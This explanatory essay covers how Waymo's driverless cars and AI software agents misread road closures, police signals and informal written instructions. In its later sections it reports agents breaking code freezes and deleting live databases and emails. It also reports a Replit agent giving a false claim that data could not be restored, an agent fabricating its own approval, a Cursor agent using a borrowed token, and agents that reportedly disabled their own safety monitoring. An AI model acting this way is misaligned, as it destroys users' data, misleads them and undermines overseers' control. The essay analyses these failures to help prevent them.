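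Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. It also said it was refining the confirmation checks and would improve its emergency procedures and its training for first responders. Sharing the power-cut information is sensible because it resolves the same uncertainty for every car at once. But it won't help if something else confuses them all, such as an earthquake, the example Koopman gave. Cars also need an estimate of how long a reply will take and a safe way to clear the junction if none comes.

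A quick answer can also be wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports that a Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin in January 2026 and asked remote staff whether the bus had active signals. A staff member wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, though there was no crash.

If staff in the wave example answered wrongly 2% of the time, the car in ordinary traffic should wait rather than ask until *p* reached about 0.77, up from 0.3. Below that threshold, even the small chance of a mistaken "go" outweighs the time a question might save. So a car should treat an answer as strong evidence and keep checking it against what its own cameras show.

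### When nobody can answer

People who supervise software agents can end up with a queue of questions too. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, modelled several agents that share one person's attention. Each can ask the person, search existing records for the answer, or do work that doesn't depend on the answer. They showed that an agent's own uncertainty isn't enough to decide when it should ask. An agent with other work to do may be better off asking early, working while it waits for a reply, and withdrawing the question if it finds the answer first. In simulations, their method of coordinating the agents cut total costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules.

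Much of this applies when the person who made a mark has gone home. Suppose a cleaning robot working at night finds tape across a storeroom door. It can message the site manager, clean the other rooms and search the maintenance log for an explanation. Say there is a 60% chance that the log explains the tape, and each search has a 50% chance of finding the entry if it exists. By Wang and colleagues' formula, the first search has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 21% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 14% chance. The robot should soon stop searching and leave the storeroom uncleaned until somebody replies.

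If the robot can't put off the job, it should prefer steps it can reverse. By the earlier threshold for permissions, it would need to be 99% sure if a mistake were 100 times as bad as a needless wait. If it could undo the mistake, and doing so were only twice as bad as a needless wait, being about 67% sure would be enough.

But whether a step is reversible can depend on what the mark means. Opening the storeroom for a quick look is easy to undo if the tape marks a stiff lock, but not if it seals the room after a pest treatment. So the robot should check that it could undo the step under every plausible meaning, including the less likely ones.

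The robot should also leave the tape where it is, because other people may rely on it and would probably take its removal as a sign that the room is safe to enter. If the robot has to disturb the tape in an emergency, it should put it back or tell someone straight away.

A useful report to the manager would include a photograph of the tape, its location, the robot's best guess at what it means and the work left undone. The robot shouldn't treat silence as permission, but it can send a reminder or contact someone else with authority over the room, so that forgotten tape doesn't keep the storeroom dirty for months.

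### Acknowledgement and repair

When the signaller is present, an agent can often show what it has understood instead of asking a formal question. This acknowledgement lets the person correct a mistake, which is called repair. For example, if a shopkeeper points towards two stacks of boxes, a delivery robot can turn towards the left-hand stack and pause. The shopkeeper can then point again if she meant the other one.

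Acting first can be more efficient than asking if mistakes are easy to correct. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ambiguous questions, both with and without a chance for the simulated user to correct its answer. When corrections were possible, REVOIR asked fewer questions, and the user had to clarify less often, even counting the corrections. The other methods tested didn't adapt in this way. A wrong answer in a chat may waste only a few seconds of the user's time, but a correction can't undo the harm after a car hits someone.

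The car can acknowledge the signal with a movement small enough to be safe. Suppose it is 90% sure that the officer's wave means "go", and it has room to edge forward half a metre and stop. After it does this, there might be a 95% chance that she keeps waving if she meant "go", but only a 2% chance if she meant something else, because she would then probably put up a hand. If she keeps waving, the probability that she means "go" rises to 99.8%, just above the 99.7% that the car needs in ordinary traffic. It can then go without asking remote staff, provided that the junction is clear.

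An acknowledgement needs to be specific. If a robot says only "understood", the person can't tell how it has interpreted the signal. A reply such as "I'll leave the left-hand door shut and use the other one" would let them spot a mistake immediately. The acknowledgement also has to come early enough for the person to object, and in a form that they will notice. A message on a screen inside an empty robotaxi, for example, is no use to an officer standing in front of it.

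An agent should be careful about what it infers when nobody objects. If the officer keeps waving as she watches the car edge forward, that is good evidence that the car has understood her. If she has turned to deal with another driver, she may not have seen it move.

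## How driverless cars misread road closures and police officers

In 2026, Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo issued three recalls because its cars had driven into closed freeway lanes or mishandled a police officer's directions. In the United States, a recall is a formal report of a safety defect and its remedy, which for Waymo is usually a software update. Waymo writes the reports and sends them to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, which publishes them. The explanations of what went wrong are therefore the company's own. Some are detailed enough to show whether a car missed a signal or noticed it and then did the wrong thing.

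### Ramp signs in Phoenix and cones in the Bay Area

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past a ramp-closure sign into a freeway construction zone. Five more cars made the same mistake on 19 April. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars did not recognise the signs, although the closures had been planned. Waymo restricted its freeway driving until it had taken steps to improve how its cars learned of and responded to closures.

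On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered freeway lanes where construction was under way, this time by driving between the cones that closed off the lane next to them. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and on 8 June it decided to recall the cars. Recall 26E035 covered all 3,871 cars with its fifth-generation system that could drive on freeways without a person at the wheel.

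Waymo described the remedy only in general terms in the first version that NHTSA published, dated 17 June, but gave more detail in the amended version of 2 July. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight against other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that the car may be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures and to let remote staff do more if a car enters one. It began updating the cars on 16 June, started to return to freeways on 25 June and finished the update by 29 June.

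Slowing down is a good response to weak evidence. A car that is only 20% sure it has entered a work zone may not have enough reason to stop on a freeway, but it can reduce its speed with little downside while it looks for workers and equipment.

The 13 cars made their mistakes on just three days. A closure that confuses one human driver is often clear to the next, but Waymo's cars run much the same software, so a layout that confuses one may confuse every car that follows. The count is therefore a poor measure of how many closures would confuse the software, but it does show that one such closure could send a whole line of cars towards a road crew.

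### Failing to see a closure and choosing to enter it

Waymo said the May incidents might have resulted from "failing to recognize the construction zone", "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both. The first is a failure to notice or interpret the signal, whereas a car with the wrong priorities may have interpreted the cones correctly and still made a bad choice.

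Suppose there is debris ahead of a car, and it could avoid the debris by moving into the next lane, which cones have closed. Let *p* be the probability that the software gives to the lane being closed, *Z* the harm it assigns to entering a closed lane, and *K* the harm it assigns to staying where it is. If moving into an open lane would do no harm, the car changes lanes when

*pZ* < *K*

Suppose the correct values are 100 for *Z* and 5 for *K*. If the software misses the cones and sets *p* at 0.02, *pZ* is 2, which is less than *K*, so the car moves over. Suppose instead that the software detects the cones and sets *p* at 0.98, but greatly overestimates the danger of the debris and sets *K* at 120. *pZ* is now 98, which is still less than *K*, so the car moves over again.

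The two cars behave identically but need different repairs. Better cone detection wouldn't help the car that gives the debris too much weight, because it would enter the lane even if it detected the closure with certainty. The car that misses the cones would benefit little from better priorities, since with *p* at 0.02, *Z* would have to be more than 250 to keep it out of the lane.

Engineers can't simply set *Z* so high that a car never enters a closed lane. If a lorry stops suddenly in front of the car and the car has no time to brake, an empty lane behind cones may be the safest place to go.

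One way to tell the errors apart is to replay the incident in simulation and tell the software that the lane is closed. If the simulated car still moves into it, the software's priorities are wrong. If it stays out, the original car probably hadn't recognised the closure. Waymo's report includes both causes, and its remedy addresses both.

### School buses and a wrong guess about intent

Waymo's December 2025 recall over school buses is a clearer case of wrong priorities, because the cars had already stopped or begun to stop. American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop arm while children get on and off, and drivers must generally wait until the signals end. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some Waymo cars drove on while the lights were still flashing or the arm was out.

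Waymo designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on to clear the path.

The feature had caused no such trouble before the August release. A change to how the software predicted intentions had undermined its response to one of the most explicit signals on the road. Any agent that learns to infer what people want can make the same mistake, letting a guess about someone's aims override what they have plainly signalled. OpenAI's rule that inferred preferences must not override explicit instructions guards against this in software agents. Waymo's remedy was similar. Its cars no longer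 put getting out of the way ahead of waiting for a school bus with its signals on.

Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions related to the fault. The Austin school district had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2025). In one case, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

Waymo finished installing the update on 17 November 2025, but violations continued. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering nearly 3,000 cars to determine whether the update had failed. Reuters reported in *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

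At least one later violation had a different cause, a wrong answer from a member of Waymo's remote staff in January 2026. There may be other causes. When NHTSA had earlier asked Waymo for information, it defined the problem to include passing a bus that was preparing to load, loading or finishing. When a bus's arm has only begun to move, the car has to make a prediction, whereas a fully extended arm is an order to stop. Fixing one reason that cars drive off can therefore leave other reasons in place.

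### Burlingame and the traffic break

Waymo's freeway problems returned in the autumn, after the June software update. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The last three probably involved the cars that entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

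Public accounts don't explain why the cars entered at Burlingame, so it's unclear whether they missed the closure or gave something else priority. Waymo described the wider defect as one in which a car may enter a closed lane and continue driving in it. Continuing is a separate mistake, because a car that has entered by accident soon gets more evidence of the closure, such as cones on the wrong side, parked machinery and people on foot. Even if the car initially put the chance of a closure at only 5%, a few such sights should raise that estimate enough to make it slow down and look for a safe way out.

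In the other November incident, a Waymo car tried to get past a California Highway Patrol traffic break on Interstate 280. Hogan explains that in a traffic break, one or more patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so nobody can pass. This opens a gap in the traffic ahead, where crews can clear debris or deal with a crash.

Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes a Waymo car approaching a line of traffic that officers were holding while debris was cleared from the road. The car edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated. An officer swerved into the gap to block it, and the car eventually returned to its lane. Rivers adds that it had driven briefly onto the shoulder. Potter dates the encounter to 6 November, but Rivers places it a day after three cars drove into a construction zone, which would make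 it about 10 November.

The officers were in marked cars on a public freeway, so their authority was hardly in doubt. The car more likely failed to interpret their signal. Its software may have treated the patrol cars as ordinary obstacles with a gap between them, or as emergency vehicles at the scene of an incident, which drivers often pass slowly and with plenty of room. In the second case, the patrol cars were an invertible signal, because flashing lights usually mean "pass with care" when they are on the shoulder but "stay behind us" when they are spread across every lane.

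Hogan worked this out without knowing the convention. His first traffic break, soon after he moved to California, confused him, but he saw officers swerving in front of him with their lights on and stayed behind them. Royka and colleagues' model may explain how he understood. Weaving across a freeway is an inefficient way to travel, so the movement probably has something to do with the drivers behind. Since the officers are also blocking every lane, there are few things they could plausibly mean. Hogan is only one driver, though, and he had the advantage of knowing how police officers usually behave.

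The car should have stayed where it was even if its software couldn't interpret the patrol cars. The drivers around it had stopped, which was evidence that the road ahead was closed, and waiting with them would have delayed it by only a few minutes. Under the threshold for warnings, even a small chance that the officers wanted everyone to stay back was enough reason to wait.

The car's retreat doesn't show that it eventually understood. The officer who swerved into the gap stopped the car by blocking its way, like one of Grice's policemen, and a skip parked there would have worked just as well.

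### California's freeway ban

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars in the state, announced on 17 November that it had barred Waymo from freeways as of 11 November. The DMV considered the cars an "imminent hazard", Kelety (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*.

KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* includes a fuller explanation from DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman. He cited "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" where people and equipment were present, and said that the traffic break had contributed to the decision. He added that the November incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective action after the events of 18 May. So the DMV was reacting partly to the failure of those earlier measures.

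Waymo must show that its driverless cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions before they can return to California freeways, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The company said it was working with the state to resume service, and it also paused driverless freeway trips in its other markets. It plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

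### When an officer goes out of sight

On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, which together appear to cover its entire driverless fleet of 4,488 cars, including those with its newer sixth-generation system. One concerns closed freeway lanes. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy and meanwhile kept the cars off freeways.

The other recall concerns manual traffic control, in which a person directs vehicles by hand. It followed a collision, about which Reuters gave few details. A Waymo car had followed an officer's directions at an intersection before something temporarily hid the officer from view. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Together, the two accounts suggest that the car stopped when signaled, then moved off once it could no longer see the officer.

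If that is right, the car's software detected the signal, interpreted the gesture correctly and treated the officer as having authority, but was wrong about how long the instruction lasted. Clark found that the end of a sustained gesture has its own meaning. An officer who lowers her hand may well be releasing the traffic, but when a van passes in front of her, her instruction still applies. Software that responds only to what the cameras currently show can't distinguish these events, because the raised hand disappears in both cases.

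A car therefore has to remember the instruction and estimate whether it still applies. Suppose that officers hold traffic for another 30 seconds on average, and that the hold is equally likely to end at any moment. The probability that it's still in force *t* seconds after the officer disappears from view is then

*P*(still held) = *e*^(−*t*/30)

After five seconds, there is an 85% chance that the hold still applies. To be 99% sure that it has ended, the same threshold as in the earlier permission example, the car would have to wait about 138 seconds if it relied on elapsed time alone. These figures are invented, but waiting more than two minutes is a poor plan at a busy junction. The car would do better to stay still until the van passes and then look at the officer again. If its view stays blocked, it can contact remote staff.

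Waymo finished the update for this fault on 6 November, nearly two weeks before it filed the recall. Outside evaluators had examined how its cars responded to hand signals in 2024, but a test in which the officer stays in view would not expose this kind of fault.

### How much of this is about improvised signals

Most of the record concerns formal signals. The *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices*, the US national standard, covers closure signs and cones, including how road crews should arrange them. NHTSA's request for information about school buses also defined traffic control devices to include signs, signals, markings and "channelization devices", which include cones.

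| Incident | Signal | How standard the signal is | What probably went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, from September 2025 | Flashing lights and a stop arm | Fully standard, with legal force | The car put clearing the way above waiting |
| Phoenix, April 2026 | Ramp-closure signs | Standard signs | The car didn't recognise them |
| Bay Area, May 2026 | Cones along a closed lane | Standard cones in varying layouts | The car didn't recognise the closure, gave another hazard priority, or both |
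| Burlingame, November 2026 | An active construction closure | Probably standard devices in a particular layout | Not publicly known |
| Interstate 280, November 2026 | Patrol cars holding every lane | A police routine that officers adapt as they go | The car may not have understood what the officers wanted |
| Manual traffic control, recalled November 2026 | An officer's hand signals | Familiar gestures in a personal style | The car seems to have treated a hidden signal as a finished one |

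The recalls cover 24 incidents at closed roads or lanes: six in April, seven in May and 11 in the autumn. The public record describes only one attempt to pass a traffic break and one collision under an officer's direction. Two cases are too few to show how often driverless cars misread improvised signals, and nobody has published how often the cars read them correctly.

The failures with standard devices are still relevant because drivers can have to infer part of what even a standard device means. Cones are partly a message, like the chair in the parking space. The manual can specify a cone, but the driver has to see that a particular row of cones forms a boundary. On 18 May the cars fitted through the gaps between the cones. A person normally understands that the gaps aren't meant for traffic, since a crew that wanted to let cars in would have left a wider and more obvious opening.

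A car that fails on standard signs is not necessarily even worse at improvised ones. Missing a ramp sign may be a problem with cameras, maps or training data that has little to do with understanding people. The traffic break and the hand signals are better evidence of difficulty understanding people, but there are few such cases and their causes are less certain.

These incidents also barely test one of the four judgements, whether the signaller has the right to direct traffic. In every case the signaller clearly had that right, so the incidents don't show whether the cars could tell an officer from a prankster.

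### Waymo's position and its crash record

Waymo said the autumn closed-lane events caused no reported collisions or injuries. Its spokesperson told Paoletto that the cars had driven on California freeways for years before public rides began there in November 2025. Waymo also argues that its cars are much safer overall than human drivers. In its analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which Fortune reported, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

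That is a large difference over many miles, and a good reason not to judge the cars by a few striking videos. But it doesn't settle whether they should drive on freeways. Waymo did the analysis itself, and it ended in June, before the autumn incidents. It also combines all kinds of driving, so a rare but serious fault in construction zones might not change the total much.

Eleven incidents without a collision do not show that entering a closed lane is safe. If one in ten such entries led to a collision, there would still be about a 31% chance of seeing none in 11. The three cars on 9 November may also have entered the same closure within a short time, which would make the evidence even weaker.

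A more useful figure would be the share of closures that the cars handle correctly. Eleven failures would be a rate of 1.1% if the cars had met 1,000 closures, but only 0.011% if they had met 100,000. The public reports don't include the total number of closures the cars met. Without it, outsiders can't say whether the June remedy made entries rarer or whether the cars met more closures in the autumn.

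The strongest argument against the ban is that, if Waymo's cars are also safer than human drivers on freeways, sending their passengers back to ordinary taxis may cause injuries that nobody will trace to the DMV. However, the 82% figure isn't specific to freeways, and the people most at risk from this fault are road workers on foot. The ban also still allows the cars on city streets, where they have most of their experience. Two remedies in one year did not keep the cars out of construction zones, so it seems reasonable to ask Waymo for better evidence before they return to freeways.

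### Replacing improvised signals with formal ones

Authorities could send cars the information that cones and gestures convey in a form that needs no interpretation, instead of training cars to read those signals. For example, a road agency could publish a digital work-zone feed that lists the location, times and lanes of each closure in a standard data format. A car could then receive notice of a closed ramp before the sign came into view. The feed would also be good evidence that the closure was official, because the agency controls it.

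A feed might well have prevented the Phoenix incidents, since those closures were planned. But road crews may start early, finish late or close a different lane from the one on the plan. If there are cones across a lane that the feed lists as open, the car should treat the lane as closed. It should normally also keep out of a lane that looks clear but is listed as closed, and let its operator check with the agency.

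Suppose, for illustration, that a car's cameras miss 5% of closures, that 80% of closures are planned, and that a feed lists 90% of the planned ones and none of the others. The car keeps out if either the cameras or the feed indicates a closure. If the two sources fail independently, the car misses only 0.5% of planned closures but still misses 5% of unplanned ones. Its overall miss rate falls from 5% to 1.4%, but about 70% of the remaining misses are unplanned closures, such as those marked by a driver's warning triangle or a patrol car parked across a lane. As the feed lists more of the planned closures, improvised signals like these will account for a larger share of the remaining errors.

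California has also adopted a formal system for emergencies. Under the rules in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), local emergency officials can send a company an electronic order that closes an area to its driverless cars. The company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes of the order, and no more cars may enter. Companies must also answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, provide a two-way link to the car and let responders take manual control. The DMV approved the rules in April 2026, and some were due to take effect over the following months.

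These exclusion zones suit a large fire or a shooting, where officials want every driverless car out of several streets. They could also prevent a queue of stuck cars, which is easier than clearing one. They are less useful for a traffic break, because the patrol cars are moving, the operation may last only a few minutes, and a car at 65 miles an hour covers more than two miles in the time the company has to send its instructions. On Interstate 280, the Highway Patrol had no contact with Waymo before or after the encounter, and the officers improvised the block.

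An area on a map is also too coarse for many instructions. An officer at a junction may want one lane to wait, the next to turn left and a single van to reverse out of the way. Even a car that obeys an exclusion order has to leave the area, and it's most likely to meet an officer directing traffic by hand on the streets around an emergency.

Authorities could put transmitters on patrol cars or use cones that broadcast their positions. These would help where crews had them and switched them on, but a motorist who has just seen a bridge collapse can warn other traffic only with her arms and whatever is in her car.

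## Informal instructions and makeshift warnings to software agents

Software agents also receive improvised signals, mostly in writing. A manager types "code freeze until Monday" into a chat, meaning that nobody should change the software before then. Someone names a folder "old_do_not_delete". A programmer writes "temporary" above a few lines of code and never returns to them. A user sees something going wrong and types "stop". None of these signals limits what the agent can do, so if it issues a command to delete the folder, the computer will carry it out.

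Written instructions, like tape across a door, often outlast the reason for them. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test in which a project's instruction file no longer matched its working code. Where the two conflicted, agents followed the code only about 4% of the time. In 20 of 80 runs, the coding agent Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the outdated file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Adding one sentence raised the share of choices that matched the code to 91%, so the agents could give the file less weight.

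A comment such as "temporary" shows that the programmer planned to replace the code, but it doesn't give anyone permission to remove that code now, and other parts of the software may have come to depend on it. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) reports that removing markers such as TODO and FIXME, which programmers use to flag unfinished work, had a negligible effect on how agents went about their tasks. But the experiment compared how much work the agents did, so it can't show whether they heed a comment when it matters.

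### The Replit code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit. He had declared a "code and action freeze" and told the agent to show him all proposed changes before making them, according to SFist (2025). The agent deleted his live database anyway. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported.

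When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had panicked at empty query results and had broken an explicit instruction to wait for approval. It also told him that he couldn't restore the data, but the rollback function worked when he tried it. The agent's explanation deserves no more trust than that advice, since a language model can write a plausible account of a mistake without any record of what caused it. Public accounts don't show whether the agent lost track of the freeze, took it to cover code but not data, or gave some other goal priority.

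This signal was not hard to read, because Lemkin's authority and meaning were clear. On 20 July he posted a complaint that such tools had "no way to enforce a code freeze". Seconds later, the agent broke the freeze again, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025).

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company had begun automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and started work on a planning-only mode, where users can discuss a project with the agent without risk to the code. None of these changes relies on the agent interpreting a freeze better. Separate databases and rollback limit the damage if the agent misreads an instruction, and the planning mode would give users a formal way to express what Lemkin was trying to convey in chat.

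### A forgotten rule and a borrowed token

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked the agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, but it deleted more than 200 emails from her larger main inbox, according to TechBriefly (2026). She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it.

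According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue said the agent had lost her instruction during context compaction, in which the software replaces a long history with a summary to make room for more. The instruction still applied, but the software no longer had it, as apparently happened with the Waymo car that lost sight of an officer.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes a simulation of the same situation, in which the user never approves a deletion. No agent deleted anything before compaction, but 30 of 100 did afterwards. Repeating the rule after compaction cut this to 13 of 100, so forgetting explains more than half of the failures. In one of the remaining 13, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted an email. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) recommends that agents keep prohibitions, approval rules and stopping conditions in a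 lasting record, while compressing the rest of their history more heavily.

A typed "stop" works only if the agent reads it before issuing the next command. A button that shuts the agent down doesn't depend on interpretation. But shutting down halfway through moving files could leave some of them incomplete, so an agent that reads "stop" should start nothing new, leave things in a safe state and report what it hasn't finished.

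On 24 April 2026, an agent from the coding company Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that it did this with a single call to PocketOS's cloud provider. The agent had been working on a routine task in a test environment when a credential didn't match. According to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026), it looked for a fix on its own instead of asking, and found an access token in an unrelated file.

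Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, notes that the agent's instructions prohibited destructive or irreversible commands unless the user explicitly asked for them. So the company had put its warning in writing. But a general ban helps only if the agent recognises that a particular command is destructive, and an agent that believes it is working on a test copy may not.

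### Reading an instruction too broadly

Lemkin and Yue set limits that their agents failed to keep. Agents can also take a request to permit more than it does. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's internal incident log. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on the same code. The agent deleted branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it without checking whose it was. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

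A general rule to take instructions more literally, or less literally, would therefore fix one kind of error and worsen the other, because "clean up" should cover less than the agent assumed and "freeze" should cover more than the code.

### How agents handle vague tasks

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured how coding agents cope with missing information. The study used 500 real software problems that human reviewers had judged clear enough to solve. A language model rewrote each as a short summary, keeping the technical terms but dropping details such as error messages and code samples. Agents attempted the problems in three conditions: with the full description, with only the summary, and with the summary plus a simulated user who had the full description and could answer questions.

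Every model solved significantly more problems when the researchers required it to ask questions than when it had only the summary. The largest gain was 74% in relative terms, which would take a success rate of 20% to about 35%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the performance it had with full descriptions, while Llama 3.1 reached only 54%. The models that asked better questions looked through the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there.

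By default, though, the models almost never asked questions. In a separate test, the researchers mixed full and summarised problems and told the agents that they could ask questions. With the strongest encouragement, Claude Sonnet 4 was right about whether to ask in 89% of cases. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any of the prompts. Under the two stronger prompts, Llama 3.1 asked unnecessary questions on more than 90% of the full problems. The summaries were vaguer than most real vague requests, which tend to keep some concrete details, so missing information is probably harder to notice in real work.

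Those models are now old, but later ones still differ widely in how often they ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* reports that, in 100 sessions per model on vague office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they did ask, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through the task and Claude's 50%, by which point an agent may already have deleted something.

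*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines the mistakes agents make when they act without asking. The researchers worded each of 69 routine software operations tasks, such as deleting stale branches, in 32 ways. The versions differed in how clear the intended action was, how precisely they identified the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. The agents could run commands without asking for approval. In the runs where they acted, they changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary 56% to 68% of the time, depending on the agent.

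Vague targets reduced performance the most. When the instruction named the exact object, 68% of the runs in which agents acted were both correct and within bounds. When it used a phrase that could fit several objects, such as "the old one", only 9% were. The potential damage barely affected whether agents acted. They did so in 65.5% of runs where a mistake would stay contained and 64.0% where it would spread through a shared or live system. Under the threshold for permissions, they should have been far more reluctant in the shared systems. The agents used fairly small models, but the software around a model also mattered. The same model asked questions in 31.8% of runs under one program and 10.5% under another.

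Makeshift warnings usually set limits, and unclear limits cause a failure that is easy to overlook. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, on 48 tasks in which the goal, the background information or the restrictions were deliberately unclear.

| What the agent received | Runs that finished the task | Runs that kept within the limits | Runs that did both |
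|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Ambiguous restrictions | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| No stated restrictions | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When the goal was ambiguous, the agents usually left the work unfinished, which a user would notice. When the restrictions were ambiguous, the agents finished nearly as often as before but broke the rules in more than half of all runs. The bottom row is a harsh test, because nobody had told the agents the rules. The row for ambiguous restrictions is closer to the case of a folder marked "do not delete". Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the agents' questions would have raised success by only about three percentage points when restrictions were unclear, since the agents seldom asked about them.

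When an instruction is incomplete, an agent can sometimes find what is missing in the project instead of asking the user. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, examined 100 real sessions between users and coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out something that later proved necessary. Agents could have inferred about half of the useful later requirements from the project. In one example, a user asks for a feature that retries failed payments. The payment records show that the "failed" payments have usually gone through, so an agent that reads them will know to avoid charging customers twice.

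Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks of this kind, in which the agent could discover every missing requirement by investigating. On their first attempt, eight leading models succeeded 53 to 67 percentage points less often than they did with full instructions. GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate fell from 64.1% to 10.9%. Telling the models to treat the instruction as evidence rather than the complete specification raised their first-attempt scores by 16 to 34 points over a literal approach. But in 21 of 100 failed runs that the researchers audited, the agent's own test had shown the problem and the agent never fixed it.

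### Freeing disk space

Suppose a user asks an agent to free 20 gigabytes on a shared computer because a program keeps crashing for lack of space, and the agent finds a 40-gigabyte folder called "old_do_not_delete". *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) uses a similar request to show what people leave unsaid. Someone who asks an assistant to delete old documents to free up space doesn't mean to include active projects or files without a backup.

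Someone who puts a warning against deletion in a folder's name does so deliberately. The warning is for anyone who might delete the folder, which now includes the agent. However, the name may have come with a copy of somebody's old disk, in which case the warning was about the original folder.

A folder named "old_do_not_delete" most obviously means that the contents are old but somebody still needs them. But a user may instead have had a folder called "do_not_delete", made a newer one, and put "old" in front of the earlier name, in which case "old" cancels the warning. The second reading is much more likely if a more recent "do_not_delete" sits beside it. An agent can also check when anyone last opened the files and whether any program refers to them. It shouldn't read the name so narrowly that it empties the folder and keeps only the folder itself.

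The computer's records may show who created the folder. If the user created it, she can overrule her own warning, but a general request to free up space doesn't overrule it. If a colleague created it, the user may have no right to delete it. AI companies' rankings of instructions give a folder name no authority by default, but the agent should still treat the name as information about what deletion might destroy.

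**What should the agent do?** The figures below are made up, with a 10% chance that somebody still needs the folder and the trouble of answering a quick question set at 1.

| Option | Cost if somebody needs the folder | Cost if nobody does | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | 500 | 0 | 50 |
| Archive it on another drive | 12 | 2 | 3 |
| Skip it and find the space elsewhere | 0 | 0 | 0 |
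| Skip it when there is no space elsewhere | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Ask a user who can answer now | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ask a user who is away until tomorrow | 21 | 21 | 21 |

The agent should first look for the space elsewhere, for example in temporary files that programs can recreate. If it finds enough, it can leave the folder alone and mention it in its report, so the user can decide later without delaying the work. If there isn't enough and the user is available, it should ask. If the user is away and the program can't wait, archiving the folder is best. Deleting the folder is better than asking an available user only if the chance that somebody needs it is below 0.2%, and better than archiving it only if that chance is below about 0.4%.

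Archiving has its own risks. Moving the folder elsewhere on the same drive frees no space, and compressing it there may fail because the drive is full. Uploading it to an outside service could expose confidential files. The agent should copy the folder to a drive that the same people control, confirm the copy is complete, and only then remove the original. It should also leave a note in the old location saying where the files went, since a program or a colleague may look for them there.

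An agent can't count on noticing its own mistakes afterwards. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses reports of agents damaging files, 39% of which involved deletion. In the reports that described the agent's reaction, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. People who report damage are not a random sample of users, but the figure is a good reason to prefer steps that somebody else can reverse.

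### Permissions and interpretation

Lemkin's complaint suggests that a freeze should be enforced by a setting rather than a written instruction. If the agent had lacked permission to change the live database, it could not have deleted anything, even if it had misread him completely. PocketOS would likewise have kept its data if the token in that unrelated file had not allowed deletion.

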